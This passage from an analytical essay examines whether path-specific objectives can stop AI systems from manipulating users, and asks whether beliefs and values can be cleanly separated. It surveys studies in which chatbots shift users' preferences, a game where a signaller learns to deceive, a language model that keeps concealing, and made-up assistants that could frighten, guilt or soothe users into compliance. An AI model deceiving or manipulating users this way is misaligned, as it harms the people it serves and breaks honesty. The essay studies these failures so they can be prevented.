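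Another experiment concerned raters with different objectives, some judging whether an answer is helpful and others whether it is harmless. Raters often write their own prompts, so their objective influences both the prompt and which answer they choose. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three kinds of reward model on data in which each objective always came with its own type of prompt. All three were less than 55% accurate when applying one objective to the type of prompt that had come with the other, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy improved when the training data mixed objectives and prompt types. It also improved when the model had a separate output for each objective, and more so when training made it harder to predict the rater's objective from the model's internal features.

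The models in this experiment received each rater's objective as a label, and the researchers took the missing ratings from a dataset with synthetic labels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that developers usually cannot observe raters' objectives. They suggest asking raters to explain their choices and recommend deliberately varying the features of answers instead of relying on whatever data users produce.

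Each rater's objective also stays fixed, so these experiments do not test whether an AI system might change it. The reward model learns only from choices, so its score does not separate values from beliefs.

### Measuring beliefs and values in real users

Recent experiments have found that conversations with AI systems change people's stated preferences. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI. They also measured beliefs about each partner, and found that beliefs about how supportive or judgmental the partner would be best predicted people's choices. In two experiments, participants then had a five-minute conversation with a randomly assigned partner. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it in the future, whether or not they had originally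 wanted to.

In a 28-day study that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, 981 people had daily conversations with an AI. Their preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal. They may have changed their beliefs after finding the AI more supportive than they expected, or they may have started to care more about avoiding judgment and less about human company. Measuring beliefs before and after, as Shi and colleagues did in the shorter experiments, helps to distinguish these explanations, though it can't rule out a change in a belief that wasn't measured.

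In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 people to advise others on real dilemmas and measured the participants' values with a standard questionnaire. For one dilemma, participants either talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes or read a fixed AI-written text. The researchers had told the chatbots not to recommend a decision. People who had talked to a chatbot gave more priority to personal interests over social ones than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. By the next task, which involved no AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

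This method doesn't need a choice model, but the results depend heavily on timing. A preference model trained on choices made right after the conversation might record a substantial change in values, while one trained on choices from the next task might record none. Rahman and colleagues distinguish the values active during a particular decision from a person's broader priorities, which usually change over years. A designer would have to decide which of these the preference node represents. The conversations also took a few minutes longer than reading the text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of talking to the chatbot from that of the extra time.

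### Blocking deception

Sahbane and colleagues don't need a preference node because they block another player's decision instead. In their first game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It defends or retreats, and a second player, the target, sees this move and decides whether to attack. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

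Without a PSO, the signaller always defends. A weak signaller gets 2 points this way because the target takes it for a strong one, whereas retreating would provoke an attack and earn only 1. The PSO deletes the arrow from the signaller's move to the target's decision. The signaller gains nothing during training by influencing the target, so it learns to be honest by making the move that suits its type.

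The graph contains no variable for the target's beliefs. Sahbane and colleagues check for deception separately, using a definition from *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, by Ward and colleagues. Under this definition, the target believes that the signaller is strong if it acts as it would after seeing that this was true, and would have acted differently after seeing that it was false. Deception also requires that the signaller intended to influence the target's decision and did not itself believe the falsehood. In the game, this definition can distinguish a change in the target's beliefs from a change in its values. If the signaller had made the target lose interest in attacking, the target would hold back even after learning that the signaller was weak, so it would not count as deceived. But the check requires knowing what the target would do if it saw the truth, which is easy to calculate only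 because the researchers programmed the target's strategy.

Blocking the decision also stops the signaller from being helpful. In the second game, the signaller knows which of three numbers is correct and the target has to bet on one. The signaller usually gains when the target bets correctly, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong bet. With the PSO, it can't gain by influencing the bet, so it learns nothing. Another method, *shielding*, tests each new strategy for deception and rejects the deceptive ones. With shielding, the signaller learns to report the correct number every time. Shielding needs a safe strategy to start from, and in this experiment it checked every possible situation, which may be impractical in much larger settings.

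What drives deception is harder to establish in a language model than in a game, because researchers don't write down the model's objective as they do a player's. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports experiments that varied what the recipient knew, the role the model was playing and the objective in its prompt. All three affected the model's preferences, but the experiments did not identify a deceptive objective belonging to the model itself. A model playing a profit-maximiser continued to conceal more even when concealment worked against its stated goal. If concealment doesn't depend on the goal it appears to serve, deleting the path from concealment to that goal might not stop it.

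## Does drawing the graph already decide what counts as manipulation?

Surveys, indicators and bets on a proxy can separate values from beliefs only if the designer assumes something about the user that the data can't test. A *realist* responds that beliefs and values are real states of a person, so a graph that separates them is right or wrong even if nobody can find out which. A *conventionalist* responds that the division exists only in the model, so the graph records a decision about how to describe people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a single *cognitive state* for everything internal that affects a person's evaluations, without dividing it into beliefs and values.

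The designer needs better evidence if the graph may be mistaken, but if it records a decision, the designer needs to be able to defend that decision to users.

### Is there a fact about the user?

The realist can point to a difference between the convinced football user and the new supporter that doesn't depend on anyone's model. Suppose the film's case for the club rested on an invented statistic, and both users find out. The convinced user relied on the statistic, so they go back to paying 50 cents for the ticket, while the new supporter never relied on it and still pays 75. This test isn't conclusive, because a new supporter who took the invention as a sign that the club was in trouble might lower their belief from 0.5 to 0.25, and would then pay 50 cents too. A realist would answer that the fact still exists but is hard to learn.

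But even under realism, the designer must choose which fact the preference node represents. A person's lasting priorities are plausibly real, and so are the values that shifted only briefly in Rahman and colleagues' chatbot experiment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use the AI assistant Claude, defines values as deep principles that guide a person across situations, and excludes shallow preferences that operate only in particular ones. The designer of a recommender might represent the shallow preferences instead, since a passing enthusiasm is enough to sell a subscription. Graphs based on either choice could be accurate, but the systems using them would protect different things.

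The conventionalist's best evidence is mathematical. Spirtes showed that two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well, with a rule for translating between them. *Green and grue causal variables* extends this result to linear models in general, then examines how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, can narrow the choice of variables. The two candidate preference variables in the panda example, *P* and *P*′, are related by such a translation.

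The choice between them determined whether the system showed users the documentary or the thumbnail, so it has effects outside the model that a choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit would not. A designer who picks *P*′ for convenience is therefore also deciding what people will see.

Some choices of variables are also worse than others. Woodward (2016), in *The problem of variable choice*, starts from this assumption and defends several criteria for choosing variables, within an approach that understands causes in terms of interventions. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, show that ill-defined variables can lead standard causal search methods to false conclusions, and that breaking the data down into statistically independent components can help detect such variables. This method would not help with *P* and *P*′, because both models contain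 the same independent noise terms. So data can show that some graphs are wrong, as the realist expects, and still leave several with different implications for what to reward.

### Bob and Diana

Carroll and colleagues avoid the division partly for practical reasons. Methods that infer what people want from their behaviour also pick up hunger, moods, biases and mistaken beliefs. For example, such a method may infer that an unskilled chess player is trying to lose. Calling the result a "preference" would be misleading, so their model has a separate reward function for each cognitive state a person could be in. The system's actions can move the person from one state to another.

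They agree that it would be strange to say someone's reward function had changed when only their beliefs about the world had. But they argue that a designer who models beliefs separately still has to take a moral position, because someone must decide what the system may do to those beliefs. Presumably it should not be able to raise its score by deceiving people. To prevent this, the designer could score everything as the person would if their beliefs were correct, but the graph doesn't require this.

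Their main example concerns Bob, who may or may not become a conspiracy theorist. At each step, the system either shows him conspiracy theories, which puts him in the influenced state, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural one. In his natural state, he gives doing nothing a score of 10 and being influenced −100. Once influenced, he gives doing nothing −100 and being influenced 100. Over three steps, the totals are:

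| Whose evaluation counts | Do nothing each time | Influence each time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −300 | 300 |
| Bob in whatever state he is in at each step | 30 | 100 |

A system that maximises Bob's evaluation at each moment will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, because two later scores of 100 outweigh the initial −100. A PSO that treats his whole cognitive state as delicate and takes doing nothing as the default uses the first row and leaves him alone. Most people would probably agree with that result.

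Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which would leave her energised, or do nothing. While tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and doesn't want it to. The numbers and transitions are the same as Bob's, so under the PSO the trainer does nothing. Many people would want the trainer to nudge her, although Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this could be paternalistic.

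If the right answer is to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, no general formula based only on the mathematical structure can give the right answer in both cases. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the correct objective may not be identifiable from that structure. More data about Bob and Diana's reward functions would not help, because the example already assumes they are fully known.

An obvious objection is that the model leaves out the relevant difference, which is that Bob came to believe things that are probably false, while Diana only got some exercise. Carroll and colleagues concede that their result depends partly on an incomplete description, but doubt that designers could ever include everything morally important.

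A graph with a separate belief node would distinguish these two cases, but it would not distinguish a user persuaded by a forged document from one equally persuaded by a genuine one. The designer could add a variable for whether the document is genuine, but that would not distinguish two users who both read genuine documents, one of which was selected to frighten its reader. With each new variable, the designer makes another judgement about which differences matter. There may still be a right objective, but somebody has to supply moral information that the original graph lacked.

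### Changed values and illegitimate influence

Finding out whether an influence changed beliefs or values is therefore different from finding out whether it was legitimate. Deception and teaching both work through beliefs. Someone may come to care more about pandas after volunteering at a reserve for a month, or after using an app that shows them a crying cub whenever they try to close it. The resulting preference might be identical, but many people would object only to the app. Even a designer who could read users' values and beliefs directly would still have to decide which of these changes to reward.

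*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that some value changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. A PSO that holds all values at their default gives a system no reason to do either, but it also doesn't reward helping people with a change they would welcome.

Sharma and colleagues apply moral standards to both beliefs and values. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might persuade this person that the forest is degraded scrubland when it contains endangered species, or pressure them into thinking that economic needs should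 come before the environment. It could also mislead or pressure them into opposing the development, so the standard doesn't favour either side.

The assistant could also draft a public comment that misstates the person's position. This changes neither the person's beliefs nor their values, so a PSO would not block it even if its graph had perfect nodes for both.

They looked for these patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorting someone's beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. They mostly rated the *potential* for harm, because they often couldn't tell from a conversation what the user valued or did afterwards. A preference node built from the same conversations would often lack the same information.

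### What defenders can say

Farquhar and colleagues partly avoid the problem of separating beliefs from values, because their method doesn't require it. They define delicate state only as state that is hard to reward and easy to manipulate, and one of their examples is a person's political beliefs. A designer could put all of a user's political attitudes, factual and moral alike, into one node and hold it at its default.

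This replaces the boundary between beliefs and values with one between political attitudes and everything else, which can be just as hard to draw. Whether a vaccine is safe, for example, is a medical question that has become a political one in some countries. The new boundary also leaves users unprotected from some kinds of influence. Farquhar and colleagues treat users' loyalty as robust state, but a real platform might gain it through flattery or by making people anxious about missing out, and the same PSO would reward that too.

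Ward and colleagues offer a more general defence. Under one definition they discuss, manipulation is influence that is both intentional and covert. A system with no incentive to change users' preferences doesn't influence them intentionally, so it doesn't manipulate them, and the designer never has to decide which influences are legitimate. A commenter on their post objects that "covert" is subjective, because almost anything might appeal to somebody's biases or emotions. A PSO avoids that problem by removing the intention, so nobody has to judge whether the influence is covert. But it also removes the incentive for open persuasion, such as a doctor arguing frankly with a patient about what matters in old age.

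The defence also allows harmful side effects. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it. Without the assistant, he would keep his ambition, so a PSO that holds his preferences at their default scores a poet's life by that ambition. The system therefore pushes him into poetry, and his preferences change as a result.

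Carroll and colleagues say a system has an incentive for influence whenever every optimal policy changes how a person's reward function develops, compared with inaction. The system has an incentive to change Derek by that definition, but not by the causal one, because it gains nothing from his change of heart, which is only a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues would say that Derek's preferences are not stable, so removing the incentive is not enough to keep him safe.

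Other work in causal incentive analysis removes incentives without a preference node. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains an agent to consider only the immediate results of each action, including an approval score. Its main theorem uses the same graphical test as a PSO. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, but a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state and its immediate rewards. The designer has to divide time into steps, which is much easier than dividing a mind into beliefs and values.

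But optimizing for only one step ahead blocks manipulation only if the manipulation takes more than one step to increase reward. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets an immediate click but makes users distrust the recommender later. A system that optimizes for only one step will choose clickbait, while one that optimizes over a longer period may avoid it but find slower ways to influence people, such as encouraging addiction.

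### A health assistant

The cost of each choice of node is easiest to see in a case where informing people is the point of the system. Suppose an assistant advises people whose doctors have prescribed tablets for high blood pressure, and its reward is the share of them still taking the tablets after six months. In this made-up example, it can choose from four messages:

- An accurate explanation of the benefits, which corrects people's beliefs.
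- An exaggerated warning, which makes people think a stroke is much more likely than it is.
- An appeal to guilt, which makes people put their family's wishes above their own comfort.
- A daily reminder, which changes neither beliefs nor values.

| Message | Gain in percentage points | Credit if values are delicate | Credit if beliefs are delicate | Credit if both are delicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
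| Accurate explanation | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Exaggerated warning | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Appeal to guilt | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Daily reminder | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the delicate node includes only values, it is too narrow, and the assistant learns to frighten people with false statistics. If it includes only beliefs, the assistant learns to make people feel guilty. If it includes both, the assistant sends reminders, but the node is then too wide because an accurate explanation gets no reward. An exaggerated warning gets just as much, so if the assistant has to say something about the tablets, the objective doesn't favor telling the truth.

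Carroll and colleagues open their paper with a similar problem. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. If the soothing works by making her underestimate the risks, a PSO that protects only her values will not discourage it.

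User ratings might not correct this either. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average.

The designer could instead reward accuracy directly. What the assistant says is easier to check than what a patient believes, so medical reviewers could mark each statement true or false. If a false statement loses 30 points and only values are treated as delicate, the exaggerated warning now scores −5 and the accurate explanation wins with 10. A narrow node is less dangerous when something else penalises falsehoods. Reviewers would still miss messages that mislead by omission, such as one that describes every benefit of the tablets and none of the side effects.

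Scoring outcomes as people would if their beliefs were correct can reward lying to them for their own good. Suppose most of these patients would want to take the tablets if they understood the risks. The exaggerated warning gets more of them to take them than the accurate explanation does, so it scores higher unless informed patients would dislike being lied to enough to outweigh the benefit.

### An objective that works under every graph

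A designer who can't choose between graphs might look for an objective that performs acceptably under all of them. In fairness research, Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) tried something similar in *When Worlds Collide*. In one of their examples, a university predicts which students will graduate on time, and a prediction is fair if it would have been the same had the student been of a different race. Checking this requires a causal graph, and people may disagree about whether race affects study time only through the need to take a job, or in other ways too. They may also disagree about which paths matter. A strict meritocrat might say that hours of study should count as they are, even if race affected them.

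If the university demands exact fairness under every plausible graph, each graph adds constraints. In the limit, only predictors that give every student the same prediction satisfy them all. Russell and colleagues therefore allow a prediction to change by a small amount when race changes, and add a training penalty for each graph under which it changes by more than that.

For a PSO, the exact requirement would be that the system has no incentive to influence the preference node in any graph that fits the data. But one graph may treat a variable as a preference while another treats it as a belief. The designer would have to block influence on both preferences and beliefs, which is the same as choosing the widest node. The health assistant could still send reminders, but the objective would not reward it for explaining anything.

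The designer could instead score each action by the lowest credit it gets under any graph that fits the data. But in the football example, any belief strictly between 0 and 1 fits the user's bets after the film, so the film's permitted effect could be anything between −50 and +50 cents. A blank screen has the same range, because the user's belief and values might both have changed in ways that cancel out. All messages therefore have the same worst case, and the objective can't rank them.

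To get a ranking, the designer has to rule out far-fetched graphs. Suppose the designer assumes that a blank screen changes nothing and that the film changes either belief or values, but not both. The film's credit is then either 25 cents or zero. Its worst case is the same as the blank screen's, so the system still has no reason to show the film.

Allowing a limited amount of influence is more promising. Suppose the designer of the health assistant can't tell whether each of the first three messages works through beliefs or values, and requires that no more than 10 points of gain pass through the preference node under either graph. The accurate explanation and the reminder meet this limit, while the exaggerated warning and the appeal to guilt don't. The assistant then correctly chooses the accurate explanation, but only because it happened to have a smaller effect. The same rule would forbid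 an honest warning about a contaminated batch of tablets if it changed what 40% of patients did, and allow a lie that changed what 9% did.

Carroll and colleagues propose a different safeguard, which requires agreement between a person's possible selves instead of between graphs. A policy passes if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, they choose one for which no alternative is better for one self without being worse for another. For Bob and Diana, only inaction passes, and in such cases Carroll and colleagues suggest reconsidering whether to build the system. The rule allows more in other cases, sometimes with bad results. Charlie drinks less water than he thinks he should, and the system can make him drink more by making him anxious about dehydration. The rule permits this because every possible version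 of Charlie would rather he drank more, even though the anxiety lowers his own rating of his situation from −1 to −5.
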